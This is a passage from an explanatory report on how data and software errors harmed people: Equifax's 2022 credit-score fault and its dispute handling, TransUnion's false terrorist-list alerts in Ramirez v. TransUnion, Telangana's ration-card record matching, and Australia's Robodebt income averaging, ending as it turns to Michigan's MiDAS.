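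Ruiz probably would not have got as far as a dispute. A lender that refuses an applicant because of a credit score has to disclose the score, the main factors behind it and the bureau that supplied it. Ruiz was approved at a higher rate, and such borrowers may receive only a general notice about their credit score. Even if a notice had listed a recent late payment as the reason, she would have found no errors in her file. By the time she ordered a new score in May, the program was working again.

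### How Equifax handled disputes

A second coding error that March damaged the credit files themselves. In 46,400 files, it duplicated certain debts that consumers had already disputed, so one unpaid bill sent to a debt collector could appear as two. Equifax corrected the code on 12 April but did not finish removing the duplicates until at least November. While removing them, it found 10,000 more, some dating back to 2020. ConsumerAffairs reports that Equifax agreed in August 2026 to pay $2.2 million over duplicate collection entries.

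These consumers could at least use the dispute process, which is the subject of most of the CFPB's order. Equifax handles about 765,000 disputes a month. It sends most of them to the lender or debt collector that supplied the information, as one or two numerical codes with any documents attached. The supplier replies with a two-digit code, and in the vast majority of cases Equifax followed that code without review. It did so even when it held documents that contradicted the reply.

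Information that consumers provided in their complaints was easily lost. People who complained online had to choose from a short menu that covered less than a quarter of the codes. Equifax rejected otherwise reliable documents for showing only part of an account number, and did not tell people why. Contrary to the company's own rules, its staff never looked at most of the documents submitted through the website.

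A debt that Equifax deleted after a dispute could return to the consumer's file. Equifax blocked it only if the new entry matched the old one almost exactly, so it could reappear when a collector sold the debt to another company, and the consumer then had to dispute it again. If a consumer sent more than two disputes about the same item within 90 days, Equifax might treat the later ones as frivolous, though it had no good way of telling whether its own mistake had caused the repeated disputes.

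Some of the letters announcing results were false or made no sense. A letter could state both that an item was accurate and that Equifax had deleted it. Equifax told about 250,000 people that an investigation was still running after it had finished, and gave about 50,000 the wrong outcome for their bankruptcy. Equifax agreed to the order without admitting or denying these findings.

### How often credit files are wrong

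The best-known measurement of credit report errors dates from 2012, when the Federal Trade Commission, which helps enforce the FCRA, published a study of 1,001 randomly chosen consumers. The agency helped them review their reports from all three bureaus, and about 26% found at least one error that might affect their score. After disputes, 21% got a change to a report and 13% saw their score change. About 5% moved into a better risk category, which could mean a cheaper loan.

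One in four is the share of people who believed they had found a significant error, and one in twenty is the share for whom fixing it would probably have changed the price of credit. Neither figure is exact, because a bureau may alter a disputed item only because the lender failed to reply. The CFPB found that Equifax sometimes deleted accounts whether or not the lender had confirmed them, so some corrections may have removed true information. A bureau that accepts whatever a lender replies will also leave real errors in place. When the commission went back in 2015 to consumers whose disputes had not gone their way, nearly 70% still believed that something in the report was false.

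A 2024 study by the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports and the nonprofit WorkMoney found higher error rates, but it is weaker evidence. The organisations asked volunteers to check their own credit reports. About 44% found at least one error, and 27% found one serious enough to affect their finances. People who suspect a mistake are more likely to volunteer, and nobody verified what they reported, so the study does not show that files have got worse since 2012. None of these studies would have detected the 2022 fault, because participants were checking their files for errors and the fault produced wrong scores from correct files.

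An accurate file can also contain too little information to predict default well. In *How Costly Is Noise?* (2021), Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson linked credit data to information about borrowers' income and ethnicity. They found that scores were roughly 5% to 10% less accurate at predicting default for low-income and minority borrowers. Most of the gap came from the files, because disadvantaged borrowers more often have thin ones, with few accounts and a short history, in which a single missed payment weighs heavily. The scoring formula might also have fitted the majority best, but changing it removed little of the gap.

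Noise of this kind can cost good borrowers a loan even if it is as likely to raise a score as to lower it. A sensible lender trusts a noisy score less and leans more on the average. If s is the score, m the average and k the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between borrowers, its best estimate is

estimate = ks + (1 − k)m

Suppose two applicants both score 700, the average is 620 and the lender requires an estimate of at least 680. The first applicant has a full file, so k = 0.9, the estimate is 692 and the lender approves the loan. The second has a thin file, so k = 0.6, the estimate is 668 and the lender refuses the loan, despite the same score and a clean record. Blattner and Nelson estimated that making scores equally precise for both groups would remove about half of the difference in mortgage approval rates.

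That estimate comes from a model of the mortgage market, not from an experiment, but it suggests that correcting false entries would solve only part of the problem. Thin files also need more true information, such as a record of rent paid on time. They may also have made the 2022 error worse for some people, since one wrongly dated payment would make up a larger share of the data used to calculate the score. The published counts do not break down the affected borrowers by income or ethnicity.

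### What lenders owed the borrowers

A lender that charged Ruiz 9% on 1 April did not violate the FCRA by doing so. It had to send any required notice, but it did not have to check how the bureau calculated the score, and it could hardly have done so without the code. Most courts have held that consumers cannot sue a lender for failing to send the notice, which leaves enforcement to regulators.

Lenders' responsibility changed once they learned of the error. National Mortgage News' *Equifax settles complaint of coding error impacting scores* reports that Equifax had notified lenders and insurers by the summer. A lender that kept collecting the higher rate after that was relying on a score it had reason to think was wrong. The FCRA does not clearly require the lender to reopen the loan. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette reported that when Pennsylvania settled with Equifax in 2024, the state's attorney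 general could only "hope" that more lenders and insurers would adjust their rates and refund overpayments.

Some lenders compensated consumers and Equifax covered the cost, according to WHEC's *Consumer Alert*, a television report on the New York settlement. This is a sensible division of the work, because Equifax knew the correct scores and only the lender knew what rate it would have offered. It works less well for people who were refused a loan, because they had no overpayment to refund and the house or car they wanted may have gone to somebody else.

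### Who paid, and how much

| Date | Settlement or order | Amount | People affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Pennsylvania | $485,000 | About 51,000 |
| January 2025 | New York | $725,000 | About 76,000 |
| January 2025 | CFPB | $15 million | Over 600,000 scored at least 10 points too low, plus people with mishandled disputes |
| August 2026 | Class action, preliminary approval | $100 million | About 4 million |

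The state settlements were small, at less than $10 for each person affected. Pennsylvania's money went to the state. NewtownPANow (2024) reports that the attorney general's office called it its most significant penalty in a consumer finance case since at least 2010. New York's payment included restitution for some of the affected residents, according to Newsday. Orrick's *New York AG obtains $725K settlement from CRA* (2025) reports that Equifax also agreed to tighten its rules for changing code and to train its developers better. The federal penalty went into a CFPB fund for victims rather than directly to the people affected in this case.

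Equifax agreed to pay much more, $100 million, to settle the class action, while denying that it broke the law. Lawyers for the consumers call the settlement the largest ever under the FCRA. Nobody has received money from it yet. A federal judge in Atlanta gave it preliminary approval on 17 August 2026 and will hold the final hearing on 22 January 2027.

The fund comes to $25 each if divided among 4 million people, before legal fees and costs. Only those who file a claim will be paid, so the actual payments should be higher. If fees and costs took a third of the fund and one person in ten claimed, each claimant would get about $167. The lawyers say that all valid claims will be treated the same. A borrower whose score moved by one point, or even rose, would then get as much as one who lost 25 points and overpaid by $1,400. Equal shares avoid the need to establish what each lender would have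 done. Anyone with a large, provable loss can opt out and sue alone.

The $100 million settlement is less than the plaintiffs could have won at trial. For a wilful violation, the FCRA allows damages of $100 to $1,000 per person without proof of loss, or $400 million to $4 billion for 4 million people. But the plaintiffs would have had to prove that Equifax acted wilfully or recklessly, and Equifax argued that such a verdict would be unconstitutional. If they had shown only carelessness, each person would have had to prove an actual loss. Given these risks, the settlement looks reasonable for the group.

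The cost to Equifax is fairly small, though. In its report for the second quarter of 2026, Equifax expected insurance to cover $60 million, leaving a charge of $40 million. Its revenue that quarter was $1.7 billion, so the charge equals about two days of revenue. The CFPB had barred Equifax from recovering the earlier $15 million penalty from insurers.

### Whether the federal order still stands

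The order appears to be in force. The CFPB's case page, *Equifax, Inc. and Equifax Information Services LLC*, showed no notice of termination in late June 2026. The order should last until about January 2031, because it runs for five years after the year Equifax had to test its new dispute forms on consumers.

The regulator can end the order sooner. In November 2025, the CFPB (2025) ended a 2023 order against TransUnion, another of the three bureaus, and waived any alleged breaches. By then, the CFPB had stopped all enforcement and supervision of nonbank companies, including the credit bureaus, according to American Banker's *CFPB makes early exit from consent order against TransUnion*. *CFPB Enforcement Actions Dismissed or Terminated Under Trump's CFPB* (Protect Borrowers, Consumer Federation of America, and Americans for Financial Reform Education Fund, 2026) counts 23 public enforcement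 cases that the CFPB had permanently dropped by July 2026.

It still does some enforcement in credit reporting. Goodwin's *Looking Ahead to 2026* (2026) notes that it continued a lawsuit against Experian, the third bureau, over similar failures in handling disputes. But Equifax's duty to test its code before release does little good if nobody checks whether the company complies, and an outsider could not easily tell. Borrowers in 2022 had no sign that anything was wrong until the company announced it.

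## Records of the wrong person in America and India

At Equifax, a program misread correct records. A correct record can also end up in the wrong person's file. In 2011 a car dealer turned away a man in California because a credit bureau had linked him to two strangers on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. Ten years later, officials in the Indian city of Hyderabad denied subsidised rice to a rickshaw puller's family because a state computer system had recorded him as the owner of another man's car. Both errors came from software that decides whether two records describe the same person.

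### How records are matched

Most databases don't use the same reliable identity number, so organisations match records by comparing names, addresses, birth dates and phone numbers. The simplest programs require these to agree exactly, so they miss anyone whose name two clerks have spelled differently. Amnesty International (2024) describes a three-stage method called entity resolution, which allows for such differences.

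The program first cleans the records and puts similar ones into groups, perhaps by district and first letter of the surname. Without the groups, matching a million benefit claims against a million vehicle records would take a trillion comparisons. The program then compares each pair of records within a group, field by field, and scores how likely the two are to belong to the same person. Finally, it combines all the matching records into a single profile, so one wrong match can add several of a stranger's records.

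Suppose Helen Marsh applies for a benefit that car owners can't get. The vehicle register lists a Helena Marsh, who lives down the road.

| Field | Benefit claim | Vehicle record | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surname | Marsh | Marsh | 1.0 |
| First name | Helen | Helena | 0.9 |
| Address | 14 Mill Road | 41 Mill Road | 0.8 |
| Birth date | 3 May 1958 | Blank | Not compared |

The average similarity is 0.90. If the agency's threshold is 0.85, the program counts the records as a match and Helen loses the benefit because of Helena's car. The register lacked Helena's birth date, the only field that would have clearly distinguished the two women. If it had held the date, 9 August 1983, the fourth similarity would have been zero and the average 0.68, well below the threshold. The agency could count every blank as a mismatch, but it would miss many real car owners whose birth dates are not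 on the register.

Real software gives some fields more weight than others, and often learns the weights from examples. Agreement on a common name should count for little. If one adult in 2,000 has a particular first name and surname, a city of a million adults has 500 of them. If their ages are spread evenly over 60 years, about eight were born in any given year, and the chance that another of the 500 shares a given person's exact birth date is about 2%. Adding a full birth date to the name is therefore usually enough to identify which of the 500 a record belongs to.

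Somebody also has to choose the threshold. At zero, every pair counts as a match, and if it is high enough, none does. In between, the best choice depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let p be the probability that two records belong to the same person, W the cost of a wrong match and M the cost of missing a real one. Declaring a match costs (1 − p)W on average, and leaving the records apart costs pM. Declaring a match is therefore cheaper when

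p > W / (W + M)

Suppose failing to identify a claimant who owns a car costs the agency £1,000 in benefit, and a wrong match costs it £250 in staff time when the claimant complains. The agency saves money by declaring a match whenever the probability that it is correct is above 20%. If the agency also counts £3,750 of harm to the wrongly refused family, the cost of a wrong match rises to £4,000 and the cut-off to 80%. An agency that considers only its own budget will therefore accept far weaker matches than one that counts the family's loss. With the same records, an agency can reduce one kind of error only by risking more of the other, but better records can reduce both.

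### A car buyer on a terrorist list

Sergio Ramirez went to a Nissan dealership in February 2011 with his wife and father-in-law. After the couple chose a car and agreed on terms, the dealer ran a joint credit check. The salesman then told Ramirez that Nissan would not sell to him because he was on "a terrorist list". According to the federal appeals court's ruling in *Ramirez v. TransUnion LLC* (Ninth Circuit, 2020), the salesman had seen an alert on the first page of Ramirez's TransUnion credit report that his name matched one on a Treasury Department list.

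The list names people with whom Americans may not do business, and a company that deals with one of them can face harsh fines. TransUnion had sold lenders alerts about matches to the list since 2002. Another company, Accuity, supplied the matches, using software that compared only first and last names. The alert on Ramirez's report gave the details of two listed men.

| | Ramirez | First listed man | Second listed man |
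|---|---|---|---|
| First name | Sergio | Sergio | Sergio |
| Middle name | L. | Humberto | Alberto Cedula |
| Surname | Ramirez | Ramirez Aguirre | Ramirez Rivera |
| Born | 1976 | 22 November 1951 | 14 January, 1960s |

Anyone who compared the birth dates could have seen that Ramirez was neither man. The salesman refused to look into it further or to give Ramirez a copy of the report. He eventually sold the car to Ramirez's wife on her credit alone.

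TransUnion could have prevented the mistake that the dealer missed. Before putting a tax lien or bankruptcy on someone's report, TransUnion required a match on the name and at least one other identifier, such as an address or birth date. It relied on the name alone only for the Treasury list, where a false match would do the most damage. Experian and DealerTrack also checked Ramirez against the list that same month and correctly found no match.

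TransUnion also knew about the problem. Sandra Cortez had sued it in 2005 after a false alert delayed her car purchase for hours. In 2010 an appeals court upheld the verdict in her favour and pointed out that TransUnion could have compared birth dates. Treasury officials complained that year that TransUnion's product lacked "rudimentary checks". TransUnion responded by requiring names to match exactly, so "Cortez" no longer matched "Cortes", and by changing "match" to "potential match" in the alert. It kept matching by name alone until 2013.

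Exact matching reduced the false-positive rate from about 5% to about 0.5%. If that rate is the share of people checked who got a false alert, every million checks still produced about 5,000 false alerts. Hardly any borrowers are on the Treasury list, so almost all the alerts must have been false. TransUnion could not identify any alert that had correctly matched someone on the list.

TransUnion argued in court that it had done its best, and that its customers had asked for name matches. Lenders have to screen customers, and a careful lender can respond to a name match by asking for a passport. TransUnion also told consumers in its letters that lenders were supposed to verify a match. But TransUnion itself had the information to rule out men like Ramirez, and it sold the alert on the front page of a credit report, where a salesman could easily take it for a fact about the customer.

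Ramirez then had trouble finding out what his file contained. TransUnion's staff repeatedly told him by phone that there was no alert, and the copy of the report that TransUnion mailed him left it out. A separate letter, sent a day later, described him as a potential match but did not explain how to dispute this. He cancelled a family holiday in Mexico and hired a lawyer, and TransUnion finally removed the alert after he wrote to ask. It did the same for everyone who disputed an alert, once an employee had looked at the case, so the check that would have protected them was evidently not difficult.

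### Who could claim damages

Ramirez sued TransUnion on behalf of himself and 8,184 other people. All of them had asked for their credit reports between January and July 2011 and received the separate letter. People with a false alert who never asked for their report were not part of the class, so the total number of victims was probably much larger. During those seven months TransUnion sent potential lenders reports on 1,853 members of the class and none on the other 6,332.

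A jury found that TransUnion had wilfully broken its legal duties to take care over accuracy and to show people their full files. It awarded each class member $984.22 in statutory damages, which must fall within a range set by law, and $6,353.08 in punitive damages. The total was just over $60 million. The appeals court cut the punitive damages to four times the statutory damages, which reduced the total to about $40 million.

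In June 2021 the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that only the 1,853 could claim damages for the false alerts. Howe summarises the opinions in *Court limits standing in credit-reporting lawsuit*. The dispute was about standing, the right to bring a claim in federal court. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote for the majority that the Constitution gives this right only to someone who has suffered a concrete harm. It is not enough that a company broke a law, even if Congress has allowed people to sue over it. Otherwise, he reasoned, judges would rule on matters that are not real disputes, and private plaintiffs would take over the government's job of deciding when to enforce the law.

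The majority found a concrete harm where TransUnion had sent the alert to a business, because this resembled defamation, which courts have always treated as an injury. It compared the other 6,332 files to an insulting letter that the writer keeps in a desk drawer. Courthouse News quoted Kavanaugh as writing, "A letter that is not sent does not harm anyone". Only Ramirez had standing for the claims about the confusing letters, because nobody had shown that any other class member had even opened theirs.

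Justice Clarence Thomas, a conservative, wrote the main dissent, and the Court's three liberal justices joined it. He argued that courts have long heard cases over violations of a person's private rights without requiring proof of further harm. Congress had given each consumer such a right by requiring credit bureaus to take care over that consumer's file. According to the ABA Journal's *Thomas, liberal justices dissent in SCOTUS standing decision*, Justice Elena Kagan agreed with the majority that a concrete injury is necessary but thought a real risk of harm counts as one. The Impact Fund's *SCOTUS Rules on TransUnion v. Ramirez Class Action* quotes her question of why anyone would think it speculative that a company that sells credit reports would sell one.

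Kagan's question is hard to answer on the facts. TransUnion sent out reports on 23% of the class within seven months, and many of the others probably applied for credit before or after that. A file that a company keeps for sale is also not much like a letter in a drawer. But the plaintiffs' lawyers left a gap in their evidence by presenting only Ramirez, whose experience was unusually bad. Judge Margaret McKeown, who dissented in part in the appeals court, noted that they could have called experts or other class members to show how likely a sale was.

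Under the ruling, a person who discovers a false alert before any lender sees it generally can't get damages for it in a federal court. A state court may still hear the claim, because state courts don't have the same restrictive rules, as *Standing and Privacy Harms*, a law review critique of the decision, notes. Greenberg Traurig's *No concrete harm, no standing* reports that Thomas suggested TransUnion's victory might be "pyrrhic", because companies could end up facing the same class actions in state courts.

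TransUnion settled for $9 million, and a judge gave final approval in December 2022, according to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Ramirez case reaches final approval of class settlement* (2023). The settlement covered the 1,853 and anyone else in the original class who could show that a third party had received the alert. Divided among the 1,853, it was about $4,860 each, almost as much as the $4,921 each that the appeals court had allowed. TransUnion saved about $31 million, mainly because it no longer had to pay the other 6,332. The agreement also set aside $75,000 for Ramirez and let the lawyers ask for up to half of the fund. If they received the full half, the rest of the group would get about $2,400 each.

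### Background checks that also use birth dates

Checking the birth date would have cleared Ramirez, but matching by name and birth date still produces errors. In the hypothetical city, the 500 people with the same name form about 125,000 pairs. With some 21,900 possible birth dates, about six of those pairs share a birth date. A company that searches the records of a whole country will encounter many more such pairs, along with typing errors and false names.

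Lageson and Stewart's study of 101 people in New Jersey, described earlier, tested this kind of matching against state records that police had linked to fingerprints. Missing entries were even more common than false ones. *The problem with criminal records* reports that the regulated checks left out at least one real charge for 90% of participants, and that unregulated ones, such as people-search websites, did so for 92%.

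Both kinds of error can come from relying on names. A program may miss a man's own conviction because it was recorded under a misspelled name, and then attach somebody else's conviction to him. In the University of Maryland's *CCJS Assistant Prof. Robert Stewart's latest in Criminology*, Stewart describes a participant with two drug convictions from decades ago. The man had once used an alias similar to one used by another man with a long record, so the background check listed all of the other man's charges as his, including attempted murder. Stewart thought this helped explain why the participant had always struggled to find a decent job.

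A check can omit a charge only if the person really has one, so at least 92% of the participants had criminal records. The study is therefore weak evidence of how often a background check gives a record to someone who has none. People with records may be wrongly matched more often, because they are more likely to have used aliases and their names already appear in the databases that these companies search.

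Fingerprints would prevent most of these mistakes, and Stewart suggests that states or the FBI could use them to run the checks. He accepts that this might take longer. It would also require job applicants and tenants to give their fingerprints much more often, which many would dislike.

### Ration cards in Telangana

Telangana, a southern Indian state with more than 30 million residents, matches records on a far larger scale. Its Samagra Vedika system combines up to 30 government databases into a profile of each person. The police in Hyderabad, the state capital, first used it in 2016 to profile people of interest. The state tried it on ration cards the same year and by 2018 used it for most of its welfare schemes.

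Al Jazeera and an American journalism nonprofit investigated the results in the Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India's Telangana* (2024). A ration card, officially a food security card, entitles a poor family to cheap grain. A family can't have one if it owns a four-wheeled vehicle, has an income above a limit, or has a member with a regular job or a business. Samagra Vedika searches the databases for records that would disqualify a family, and marks the family as ineligible if it finds a close enough match.

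Bismillah Bee, a 67-year-old widow who peels garlic for a living, shares three rooms with 12 relatives. Her card had entitled her and her husband to up to 12 kilograms of rice for 12 rupees, compared with about 480 rupees (nearly $6) at the market. The authorities cancelled it in 2016. They took four years to consider her application for renewal and rejected it in 2021 because the family supposedly had a car. The system had confused her husband, Syed Ali, who was dying of cancer at the time, with a car owner named Syed Hyder Ali. The husband was the person scored, but the mistake harmed everyone who depended on the card.

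A local charity helped Bee find the car's registration number and its real owner. "If we had money to buy a car, why would we live like this?" she asked the reporters. Officials accepted that the match was wrong but refused her again, this time because her family's income was too high, which the investigation found was also untrue. No official had visited her home to see how the family lived.

Syed and Ali are both common names in Hyderabad, so the two men's names were weak evidence that they were the same person. Amnesty International found from a presentation the state gave to the World Bank that Samagra Vedika seems to compare names, addresses, birth dates, phone numbers and fathers' names. Only names and addresses appear in all the databases, so when the other details are missing, the system has to rely on the fields that vary most. Telangana has several languages and many dialects, and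 clerks may write one name in many ways. A strict rule would miss many real matches, so some tolerance is justified, but it also makes the system more likely to mistake one person for another.

State rules allowed officials to overrule the result if they gave their reasons and evidence. Accepting it required neither, and an official who overruled the system would be personally answerable if the family did turn out to own a car. SQ Masood, an activist who works with the charity that helped Bee, said that local officials used to be able to explain a refusal, "but now the officials just don't know".

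### How many cancellations were wrong

Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million ration cards between 2014 and 2019 and rejected 142,086 new applications, all without notice. Together these come to about two million, which may be the source of the press figure of 20 lakh (a lakh is 100,000). Samagra Vedika can't have caused all of the cancellations, because the state did not use it for ration cards until 2016 and also removed cards for other reasons.

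Masood challenged the cancellations in court. The state's High Court refused to hear the case, but in April 2022 India's Supreme Court ordered officials to visit the families and check all the cards cancelled since 2016. The judges said the state should have been more cautious, according to The News Minute's *Should be cautious*.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Cancelled cards covered by the order | About 1.9 million |
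| Applications for a recheck | 491,899 |
| Applications processed | 205,734 |
| Applications approved | 15,471 |

Officials approved 7.5% of the applications they had processed. If the rate was the same for the rest, about 37,000 of the families who applied were entitled to a card. If it was the same for all 1.9 million cancelled cards, about 143,000 families were entitled to one.

The reporters treat 7.5% as a minimum, but the true rate could be lower, because families with a good case were probably more likely to apply and some may have become poor enough to qualify only after they lost the card. It could also be higher, since officials may have wrongly refused people a second time, as they did with Bee, and some eligible families may never have heard about the recheck. The figures don't separate wrong matches from other mistakes. The reporters visited three of the roughly ten families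 named in the court case and confirmed that the system had wrongly tagged all three.

More than nine in ten of the families whose applications the state processed did not get a card, which gives its position some support. HMRC's travel data did much worse, as 59% of the families flagged in its 2025 rollout were eligible. But HMRC counted every family it had flagged, whereas Telangana counted only those who reapplied, some of them six years after losing their food rations.

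### What the state and its supplier said

Jayesh Ranjan, the senior official in Telangana's information technology department, told Al Jazeera that in-person inspections had depended on officials' discretion and "led to corruption". He described Samagra Vedika as transparent and accountable, and said that departments had tested samples in various places and found "very high levels of accuracy". The concern about corruption is reasonable, because officials in India have diverted subsidised food, and an inspector who can grant or refuse a card can ask for a bribe.

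The state has claimed that the system "never misses the right match" and also produces the fewest false positives. It said that the system assigns a house or vehicle to the wrong person in under 5% of cases, and that it had corrected most of them. The 5% figure can't be compared directly with the 7.5% from the rechecks, because it counts wrong matches and the rechecks count families entitled to a card. Even a 4% error rate across all 1.9 million cancelled cards would affect 76,000 families.

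Ranjan's claim of transparency is much weaker. His department refused to give the reporters the system's source code or the format of its data, saying the supplier had "rights over" them. Indian law lets officials withhold trade secrets unless disclosure serves a larger public interest. Amnesty International found that the department had not considered whether disclosure would serve such an interest.

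The supplier, Posidex Technologies, advertises that its system can save a state "a few hundred crores every year", or several billion rupees, by finding people who are not entitled to benefits. The company refused Al Jazeera an interview and did not reply when Amnesty International sent it a summary of findings. Other Indian states have hired Posidex to build similar systems.

Amnesty International spent a year trying to test the software from outside. It planned to buy access to EntityMatch, the general product on which Samagra Vedika is based, and submit invented records whose true matches it knew. It could then have measured how often the program was wrong and whether it made more mistakes about some groups than others. The test never took place because access cost too much. Even a successful test would not have revealed the threshold the state uses, which may differ from the product's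 usual setting.

Nobody outside the state and Posidex therefore knows who set that threshold or how. Amnesty International suspects that money influenced the choice, because the state has to find enough ineligible claimants to justify the cost of the system. In its presentation to the World Bank, the state began with the savings and mentioned false accusations only much later. This evidence is indirect, but the state had reason to think mainly of its budget, because a family that wrongly lost its card cost the state nothing unless the family won the card back.

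People who challenged a refusal could spend years on it, win, and still get no food. Maher Bee, whose husband has a paralysed leg and can't drive, applied for a ration card in 2018. The state refused her in 2021 on the grounds that she owned a car. In November 2023 the High Court found her eligible, but she had to wait for a card until the state next issued new ones. When Telangana invited applications for new cards, it was still using Samagra Vedika to check them, according to South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024).

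## Estimated income treated as proof in Australia and Michigan

Welfare agencies in Australia and the American state of Michigan had the correct total for each person's wages, but their software assigned some of those wages to weeks when the person had earned nothing. The agencies then treated the result as proof that people had hidden income while claiming benefits. Australia's scheme, known as Robodebt, raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. Michigan's system, MiDAS, accused tens of thousands of people of fraud between 2013 and 2015.

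### How an average invents income

Jo Keane, an invented office worker, earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the tax year. She then loses her job, claims benefit for the other half and truthfully reports that she has no income. Her employer correctly tells the tax office that she earned A$26,000 that year. A program that divides this total by the year's 26 fortnights gets A$1,000 for each.

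| Per fortnight | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | Working | On benefit |
| True pay | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Income by averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Apparent undeclared income | None, as she claimed no benefit | A$1,000 |

Suppose the full benefit is A$550 a fortnight, the first A$150 of earnings doesn't count, and every further dollar reduces the payment by 50 cents. A fortnightly income of A$1,000 would cut the benefit by A$425. Over 13 fortnights, the agency would claim back A$5,525 of the A$7,150 it had paid the recipient, who owes nothing.

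If Y is the yearly total and y the true pay in a particular fortnight on benefit, the error in that fortnight is

invented income = Y/26 − y

Averaged income matches actual income only if the person earned exactly the average. Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor at the Australian National University, wrote in Austaxpolicy that averaging assumes stable earnings all year, which is unlikely for people without standard full-time hours. It works especially badly for students, because the Australian tax year and academic year don't coincide. Whiteford warned about the method in 2017. ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts* quotes his reaction at the time as "they can't possibly have done that".

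Averaging can also miss real overpayments. Under the same invented rules, someone who is on benefit all year and hides A$2,600 earned in one fortnight is overpaid A$550. Averaged over the year, that income is A$100 a fortnight, which is below the limit, so the program calculates no debt.

### How Robodebt shifted the burden of proof

The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits, developed the scheme to recover overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year. The Minister for Social Services, Scott Morrison, put it forward as a budget measure in 2015.

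The department compared the yearly pay in tax records with the income each person had reported while on benefit. If the figures didn't match, it asked the person to explain the difference and supply details of their pay. When someone did not reply, or no longer had their payslips, the department averaged the yearly figure and demanded repayment of the resulting debt.

Normally, whoever claims a debt has to prove it. The department could have required employers to hand over their pay records, and its staff had often asked for them, but now it left recipients to find the evidence. Keane would have had to find payslips that might be five years old, from an employer that might have closed, to prove income she had reported correctly.

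The department could also take the money without the person's agreement. Felicity de Somerville, a mother in Melbourne, lost A$11,500 from her bank account without warning in 2017, according to Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026). The public inquiry into the scheme later heard from mothers whose children had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

### The legal advice officials had

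Australian law based a person's benefit on their income in each fortnight, not on a yearly average. In 2014 the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for that law, advised that the planned averaging did not comply with it. Information Age's *Commission finds serious corrupt conduct in Robodebt rollout* reports that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, knew of this advice but intentionally misled Social Services officials during work on the 2015 Cabinet submission. The Cabinet approved the scheme without learning that it might require a change in the law.

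Public criticism was heavy by the end of 2016, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, looked into the scheme in 2017. Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, says in her statement *NACC’s report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026) that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, intentionally misled that investigation. The Ombudsman did not fully uncover the legal problem, and the government then cited the Ombudsman's report to defend the scheme.

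Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that tribunals hearing benefit appeals also rejected income averaging in many cases. They heard these cases in private, and each decision cancelled only the debt at issue. An appeal would have led to a more public ruling, but the department did not appeal and kept sending similar demands to other people. In 2018 an outside law firm told Social Services in a draft opinion that the averaging was unlawful, and the department left the opinion in draft.

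The Australian government stopped raising debts solely from averaged income in November 2019, five years after the first legal warning. That month it also conceded in the Federal Court that one recipient's debt, based on averaged income, was invalid.

### What the Royal Commission found

A new government set up the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes. The inquiry made 57 recommendations. Holmes called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". In the preface, which Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces, she described income averaging without other evidence as "patently unreliable". An average, like HMRC's travel records, could justify questioning the claimant but not charging them a debt.

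The inquiry also harshly criticised two bodies that should have caught the problem, the offices of the Ombudsman and of the Information Commissioner, Australia's privacy regulator (excerpts in barnoldlaw, 2023, *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*). The Ombudsman's office had been misled, which partly excuses it, but anyone could have tested the arithmetic with an example like Keane's.

### What Australia repaid

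In November 2020 the Australian government settled a class action by agreeing to repay A$751 million that it had unlawfully collected, with A$112 million in interest, according to a timeline in The Conversation. Shared among 400,000 people, the interest would average A$280, and SBS News reported that about 45% of the class got less than A$100.

Gordon Legal, the law firm behind the class action, appealed against its own settlement in September 2024, relying on what the Royal Commission had uncovered. A year later the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation. SBS News' *Government to pay further $475m to robodebt victims in class action settlement* puts the total at A$548.5 million, including up to A$60 million for administration and up to A$13.5 million for legal costs. It would be the largest class action settlement in Australian history if the Federal Court approved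 it. Only people who registered can receive a share, and late registration closed on 15 May 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

Reuters' *Australia agrees to record $309m payout to victims* (2025) puts the total cost of repayment and compensation at A$2.4 billion, but the repayments, the interest and the second deal add up to only A$1.41 billion. The remaining A$1 billion or so is close to the amount the government had demanded but never collected, so the A$2.4 billion probably includes the cancelled debts as a cost. Cancelling those debts certainly helped people, but the government gave up only money it had no right to.

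### What happened to the officials

In a sealed section of its report, the Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. The anti-corruption commission at first declined to investigate. It argued that it could not impose sanctions and that the Royal Commission had already explored their conduct fully, as Curtis reports in *National Anti-Corruption Commission drops investigation into six robodebt bureaucrats*. Its inspector then found that the head of the anti-corruption commission, who had a connection with one of the six, had stayed too involved in the decision. The anti-corruption commission opened an investigation in 2025.

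On 11 March 2026, the National Anti-Corruption Commission announced that two of the six people referred to it had engaged in serious corrupt conduct (*NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals*, 2026). They were Withnell, for misleading colleagues in 2015, and Wilson, for misleading the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission did not refer either of them for criminal charges.

The commission cleared the other four, including Morrison, by then a former prime minister, and Kathryn Campbell, the former head of Human Services. According to SBS News' *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt*, it attributed Morrison's failure to realise that the advice was misleading to departmental shortcomings. This is a fair reason not to call a minister corrupt, but it leaves open whether a careful minister would have asked how the proposal could be lawful.

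Both findings concern deceiving other officials. Nobody was found corrupt for sending demands based on averages, although those demands were what harmed the public. A corruption law aimed at dishonesty is hard to apply to an official who uses a bad method openly or never asks whether it is legal.

### How MiDAS decided that someone had committed fraud

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the $47 million Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. Employers reported wages by quarter, and the agency asked them to break the figures down by week. If an employer didn't, MiDAS divided the quarter's pay equally among its 13 weeks.

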